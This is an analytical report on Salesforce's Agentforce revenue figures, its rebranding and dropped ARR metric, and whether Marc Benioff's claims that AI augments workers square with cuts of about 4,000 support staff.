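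The best evidence against the critics is that customers buy more after their first purchase, which few would do if they had given up on the product. Miguel Milano, a president of Salesforce, said in August 2026 that half of bookings came from customers who wanted more consumption and credits, and that these sales took less time than the first ones. An earlier statistic is much weaker evidence. Channel Insider's *Salesforce’s AI Bet Starts to Pay Off* noted in late 2025 that half of bookings for Agentforce and Data 360 came from existing Salesforce customers, and took this as proof that people who try the AI tools buy more of them. But those customers may have been buying their first agent.

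### Benioff's replies

At Dreamforce in October 2025, Benioff called Agentforce the "fastest-growing product in our history". The ARR figures make this believable. His claim is also consistent with what the critics found, because Salesforce's fastest-growing product can still be a small share of its revenue, which exceeds $40 billion a year.

When Benioff said in August 2026 that "usage is exploding", he was talking about the sixfold rise in agents' use of Salesforce's applications, not answering the surveys. Many of those agents may belong to other companies. For example, a salesperson who asks Claude to update a customer record adds to this usage without using Agentforce.

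That still benefits Salesforce if it can charge for the access. It also makes the Agentforce figures harder to interpret, because ARR has included Headless 360 since that quarter. What customers pay to let a rival's agent work in Salesforce may now count as Agentforce revenue.

### The return of the old product names

In May 2026 Salesforce announced that it would report revenue in two main categories, "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other", because Agentforce was now "deeply embedded across every application" (Salesforce, 2026). Four months later it took the Agentforce name off its top products. Dina credits the discovery to The Information and dates it to the week before Dreamforce, when a company would normally be promoting its main brand heavily.

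The innocent explanation is that the earlier naming confused customers, who had known Sales Cloud for years and, once it was called Agentforce, could not easily tell whether they were buying a sales database or an agent. With the old names back, "Agentforce" again means the platform for building agents. A critic would say that Salesforce put the name on everything for a year and then found that it did not help sales. These explanations overlap, since confusion is one reason a brand stops helping sales. Salesforce also had a newer name to promote, AIforce, which Benioff was already using in the August results announcement and which became SIForce in October. The changes look more like frequent rebranding than a retreat from agents.

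### The missing ARR figure

Salesforce did not publish ARR for Agentforce in its December 2, 2026 results. Faisal, who credits Semafor with noticing first, points out that the company had published the figure in each of the previous four quarters and that it was still rising when last reported.

Salesforce instead gave investors a figure for Agentic Work Units, its own count of discrete tasks done by its agents and AI features. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports 7.2 billion in the quarter, against 4 billion "on a restated basis" for an earlier period. Faisal identifies the earlier period as the previous quarter, for which Salesforce had originally reported 3.2 billion. On the restated count, usage rose by 80% in three months. Agentic Work Units are also the company's second usage measure in a year. In December 2025, Salesforce (2025)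 put a count of 3.2 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, in the headline of its results.

A task count cannot replace a revenue figure, because the price of a task varies widely. In July, ARR of $1.5 billion was equivalent to about $375 million a quarter, or 9 cents for each of the 4 billion restated tasks. For revenue to grow as fast as usage, ARR would have had to reach $2.7 billion by October. If ARR instead grew by 25%, as it had in the previous quarter, it would be about $1.9 billion, and revenue per task would have fallen to between 6 and 7 cents. Under a company-wide license, extra tasks add no revenue until the customer renews.

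There are legitimate reasons to stop publishing the number. Salesforce increasingly includes agents in the licenses that customers already buy, so it has to decide how much of a $300 license is for the agent. During the quarter it also completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a startup that automates customer service, and would have had to decide whether to include Fin's sales in the total. Faisal repeats a more critical explanation from Semafor, that companies usually stop publishing a number when it no longer helps their story.

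The bundling argument does not explain the timing very well. In May, Salesforce described Agentforce as embedded in every application, yet it still calculated the product's ARR in August. In December, it could also separate AI products well enough to report that their bookings had grown by 180% in a year. But that growth, together with more than 220 customers who spent at least $1 million on new bookings, makes a fall in Agentforce revenue unlikely, so any embarrassing result is more likely to be slower growth.

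Salesforce's shares fell by more than 10% after the results, and Faisal puts their loss for the year at about 27%. Wheatley blames the fall after the results on the forecast for the next quarter, so the missing figure was probably not the main cause. Salesforce expected revenue of $12.14 to $12.29 billion, while analysts had hoped for $12.34 billion. It also expected contracted revenue for the coming year to grow by 9%, while analysts wanted 11%.

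Salesforce's reported revenue gave investors a better reason for disappointment. It grew 13% in the quarter, but Xinhua notes that Informatica contributed $470 million. Without Informatica, growth was just under 9%, about the same as a year earlier, when Agentforce was a third of its present size. If agents now supply a large part of Salesforce's growth and total revenue is growing no faster, the older products are slowing down, or customers are paying for agents with money they used to spend on other Salesforce products.

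## Did the job cuts contradict the promise that AI augments workers?

Benioff calls Salesforce "customer zero" for Agentforce, meaning the company tries its agents on itself first. Its support department is his main example of how agents change a workplace, and critics now cite it against him. In July 2025 he said AI would augment workers, and at the end of August he said he had cut support staff by almost half because he needed fewer people.

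### The July assurances

At the AI for Good summit in Geneva that July, Benioff responded to a question about other executives' warnings of heavy office job losses by saying, "Maybe they have AI I don't have," according to IT Pro. He said that with the AI he had, "it's not going to be some huge mass layoff of white collar workers", but a "radical augmentation of the workforce". He added that none of the customers he had talked to planned layoffs because of AI, according to *AI Agents Slash 4,000 Salesforce Jobs* (McCann, 2025) on the trade site UC Today.

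He explained his reasons in a Fortune interview published on July 30, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass* (Kahn, 2025). He said language models were perhaps 50 or 60% accurate on their own and 90% accurate with Salesforce's data, so a person still had to check the work. He thought AI "augments people", but added, "I don't know if it necessarily replaces them". If there was a way to replace people wholesale, he said, "somebody needs to explain it to me".

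Kahn asked Benioff whether support employees were moving to other jobs or the workforce was shrinking. Benioff said he was "constantly moving people around and reshaping the company", then complained about executives who spread "scary narratives" about AI layoffs.

Benioff was more open in a Financial Times essay on July 10. *Marc Benioff says AI is radically reshaping Salesforce* (Ma, 2025) quotes him as writing that some jobs "will go away—and new ones will emerge". He also wrote that Salesforce had redeployed thousands of employees, that 51% of its first-quarter hiring was internal, and that it had largely stopped hiring engineers.

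### "I need less heads"

In an interview released by The Logan Bartlett Show on August 29, Benioff said that AI agents had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, and that human staff had held about as many in the same period with similar customer satisfaction scores. He then said he had been able to "rebalance" his support headcount from 9,000 "to about 5,000, because I need less heads" (Morgan, *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division*).

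McCann called this a "stark contradiction". In July, Benioff had cited Salesforce's own experience as evidence that fears about jobs were exaggerated, but the company had since made one of the largest AI-related staff reductions that any major technology company had announced. McCann also thought the earlier hiring pauses, which Benioff had described as a way to "let AI productivity really take hold", now looked like the first stage of the cuts. McCann added that executives have good reasons to sound reassuring before cuts, because news of them can drive away staff and worry customers. Burleigh (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says his company has cut 4,000 customer service*, called the podcast remarks "a change of tune".

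The dates strengthen the criticism. On the podcast, Benioff said the department had 9,000 people a year earlier, so much of the reduction had probably happened by July. Yet Tectonic's *Marc Benioff’s AI Vision*, a blog post from a Salesforce consulting firm, quotes him as telling the Geneva summit, "We have about 9,000 human support agents." If the quotation is accurate, either he was using an old number, which is much more likely, or the department lost 4,000 people in about seven weeks. If the number was old, he was promising that AI would augment workers without mentioning that the department was already shrinking.

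Salesforce first replied that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, so the company no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles" when people left. It had also moved "hundreds of employees" into professional services, sales and customer success. Analysts pressed Benioff about the cuts on an earnings call a few days later. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that he answered that "it's hard for everybody to get their head around what's possible" and listed what Agentforce could do for customers. His answer did not explain where the 4,000 support reps had gone.

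### Where did the 4,000 jobs go?

Salesforce gave its fullest account in February 2026, in *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026). A spokesperson said the company "did not lay off 4,000 employees". The spokesperson said that over several months it had moved some support staff to growing parts of the business and left some jobs unfilled, while other staff had left of their own accord, but gave no number for any of these.

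Layoff notices are broadly consistent with the denial. US employers have to notify the authorities before large layoffs, and Layoff Tracker counts 508 Salesforce employees in the notices for 2025. Semjonova's *Salesforce Lays Off 350+ Employees Across San Francisco, Washington State, and Ireland* adds more than 30 in Ireland. Even if all of them had worked in support, which many clearly did not, they would make up only about 13% of the 4,000. The largest notice covered 262 people in San Francisco. LayoffCheck's *Salesforce Layoffs* lists 161 of them in technology and product, 97 in administration and 4 in sales, though the technology group may include some support engineers.

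The notices leave out most foreign layoffs, though, and Benioff's 9,000 was a global figure. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Salesforce was cutting more than 1,000 roles while hiring people to sell AI products. Its source did not identify the divisions, so some of those roles may have been in support too.

If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, redeployments and the known layoffs together explain at most about 1,500 of the lost jobs. Attrition, unreported layoffs abroad and the unidentified part of the February round would have to explain the remaining 2,500 or so. If attrition accounted for all of them, more than a quarter of the original department left without being laid off. That would be a lot for one year, but Morgan notes that Salesforce never clarified the timeframe.

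In December 2025, Salesforce changed its wording and said it had redeployed "roles" from support to sales, according to HR Katha's *Salesforce clarifies workforce rebalancing amid debate on AI replacing jobs* (2025). Redeploying a role doesn't require moving the person in it. A company can let a support engineer go, hire a salesperson with the same money and report no change in headcount. This reading would explain how Salesforce could redeploy hundreds of employees but thousands of roles.

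Some employees did receive severance. Salesforce's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, shows $586 million in restructuring costs for the year to January 2026, up from $461 million the year before. Most of the money went on employee transitions, severance and benefits, but the report does not break the costs down by department.

### Do the support figures fit together?

The support headcounts of 9,000 and 5,000, the conversation counts, the satisfaction scores and a 17% fall in support costs all come from Benioff or Salesforce. Morgan found no official filing that confirmed 4,000 layoffs.

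Agents took half of the conversations and the department shrank by 44%, but agents could handle half the conversations without doing anything like half the work. Divided among 9,000 people, 1.5 million conversations is only 167 each over roughly nine months, or less than one per working day. With 5,000 people it is still fewer than two a day. So either support engineers must spend much of their time on work that isn't counted, such as technical faults that take days to fix, or the count must cover only some of the ways customers get help.

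Similar satisfaction scores don't show that agents and people are equally good, because agents may get easier questions. Kahn also reports that agents resolve 85% of Salesforce's customer service inquiries, which can't mean 85% of all conversations if people handle half of them. If it means 85% of the half that agents handle, then agents resolve about 43% of the total.

The 17% cut in costs looks small beside a 44% cut in staff. Timing may be part of the reason, since Benioff gave the cost figure in July, several weeks before the podcast. If the department shrank steadily from 9,000 to 5,000 people over a year, it would have averaged 7,000, 22% fewer than at the start. If pay made up three-quarters of its costs, that year's costs would fall by 17%. These assumptions are invented and leave out the cost of running the agents, but they show that both figures can be true. On the same assumptions,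 the saving would reach 33% once staffing had stayed at 5,000 for a full year. A newer cost figure from Salesforce would help check this explanation.

The company's accounts do not show the saving. The cost of providing subscriptions and support rose by almost 10%, to $6.8 billion, in the year to January 2026. That figure also includes data centers and a few months of Informatica's costs, so support pay could have fallen even though the total rose. Moving an employee from support to sales saves Salesforce nothing overall. Sales and marketing costs rose by $1.1 billion, mainly because of employee costs.

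### Did Benioff contradict himself?

Taken literally, most of what Benioff said in July is consistent with the job cuts. He predicted that AI would not cause a "huge mass layoff" of office workers, which is compatible with one department shrinking through transfers and attrition. His remark about customers' plans was not about Salesforce, and he had written in the Financial Times that some jobs would go away. His statement "I don't know if it necessarily replaces them" is hard to defend, because a month after Fortune published it, he told Bartlett that agents meant he needed fewer people.

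AI can "augment" workers and still lead to job cuts. If an agent lets each support employee handle 80% more cases, it augments all of them. But if the number of cases stays the same, 5,000 employees can now do the work of 9,000, which leaves no support work for the other 4,000. Benioff's point that a human has to check the AI's work is a reason to keep some support staff, but not all of them.

In July Benioff talked about the gain for each worker and avoided Kahn's question about how many workers he would need. The critics are right that this was misleading, even if he said little that was strictly false.

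### Did AI cause the cuts?

In September 2025, Salesforce said Agentforce had reduced support cases so much that the company could stop replacing people who left. But in February 2026, its spokesperson told Bacudo that Salesforce "did not replace 4,000 roles with AI". Both statements can be true only if "replace" has a narrow meaning, such as firing a person and giving their job to an agent.

Salesforce had other reasons to cut jobs. FastForward's *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps* suggests that the company was under fresh pressure from activist investors, shareholders who push a company to change how it is run. Its annual report also describes restructuring as a way to improve operating margins. Managers can also respond differently to the same technology. Mitchell notes that critics pointed to ServiceNow, a rival that kept its headcount steady even though its AI agents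 were keeping 75% of support queries from reaching human staff.

Benioff also benefits from giving AI the credit, because a smaller support department is a good advertisement for Agentforce. A former employee accused him on LinkedIn of lying outright and wrote that the company's AI was "not ready for primetime". One viral post is weak evidence, but like the financial motive, it is a reason to doubt his account. AI probably did reduce the number of people Salesforce needed to replace, but nobody outside the company can say how many of the 4,000 jobs that explains.

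Reports that Salesforce came to regret the cuts do not help settle this. The headline *Salesforce regrets firing 4000 experienced staff* comes from a December 25, 2025 post on a little-known website and spread through the forum Hacker News. The post appears to draw on The Information's article about executives' declining trust in language models, which opens with how Agentforce works for customers rather than with staffing. The Tech Outlook's *Salesforce Responds to AI Layoff Reports, Says Headcount Was Rebalanced, Not Cut* repeated the claim of regret without naming an executive who had expressed it.

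The post's supporters also cited Vivint, a home security company whose Agentforce agent sometimes failed to send customers a satisfaction survey. Bacudo reports that Salesforce fixed this with an automatic trigger. These failures are fair evidence that agents can be unreliable, but they are irrelevant to whether Salesforce wanted its support staff back.

### Did total employment fall?

Salesforce's workforce grew 9% between January 2025 and January 2026, from 76,453 employees, according to McCann, to 83,334, according to Salesforce. The increase of 6,881 includes employees who joined through acquisitions, mainly that of Informatica in November 2025. Without the acquisitions, the workforce would have shrunk only if they added more than 6,881 people.

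The mix of jobs also changed. Kahn reported in July 2025 that Salesforce would hire no additional engineers, support staff or lawyers, but was hiring salespeople and "customer success" employees, who help customers use what they have bought. Benioff said this was because customers needed a lot of help to make agents work. Despite the freeze on hiring engineers, research and development spending rose by 9% in the year to January 2026, again mainly because of employee costs.

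Layoffs continued in 2026, in smaller rounds. Early in the year, Salesforce cut fewer than 1,000 roles in areas including marketing, data analytics and Agentforce itself (HR Katha). In March it gave notice of 51 layoffs in San Francisco (Singla, *Cloud Software Provider Salesforce to Lay Off 51 in San Francisco*), which may have been part of the same round. In June it cut jobs on the Agentforce, MuleSoft and Marketing Cloud teams (Sunil, 2026, *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts*). That month's notice listed 86 layoffs (JBizNews, *Salesforce Cuts 86 More Jobs, Including on Its Own AI Team*).

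Salesforce cut another 133 jobs in August. Stan (2026) points out in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* that the filings did not mention AI and that the Washington State list was mostly engineers, which does not fit the idea that AI removes routine office work first. These rounds total at most about 1,270 jobs, or 1.5% of the January workforce, though the June figure may omit people outside California.

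Benioff's statements about jobs in 2026 vary by the type of job. In April, Fortune reported that he was hiring 1,000 new graduates to prove that AI would not eliminate entry-level work. In May, Rediff's *Salesforce To Create 'Digital Labour Platforms', Not Replace Humans* (2026) reported that a senior Salesforce official still said AI would augment people, not replace them. Ten days later, Fortune reported in a headline that Benioff said almost all hiring had stopped "except in sales". In September, Kelly's *‘We remain true to our mission’* (2026) reported that Salesforce had since announced plans to increase hiring in the UK.

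Salesforce's hiring freeze continues for engineers. Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reported in June that Benioff credited AI with a 30% rise in productivity. His example was a software migration that should have taken 231 days and took 13 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A freeze like this can deprive engineers of jobs Salesforce would once have offered them, but those lost jobs don't appear in layoff notices, and the company's total headcount can still rise.
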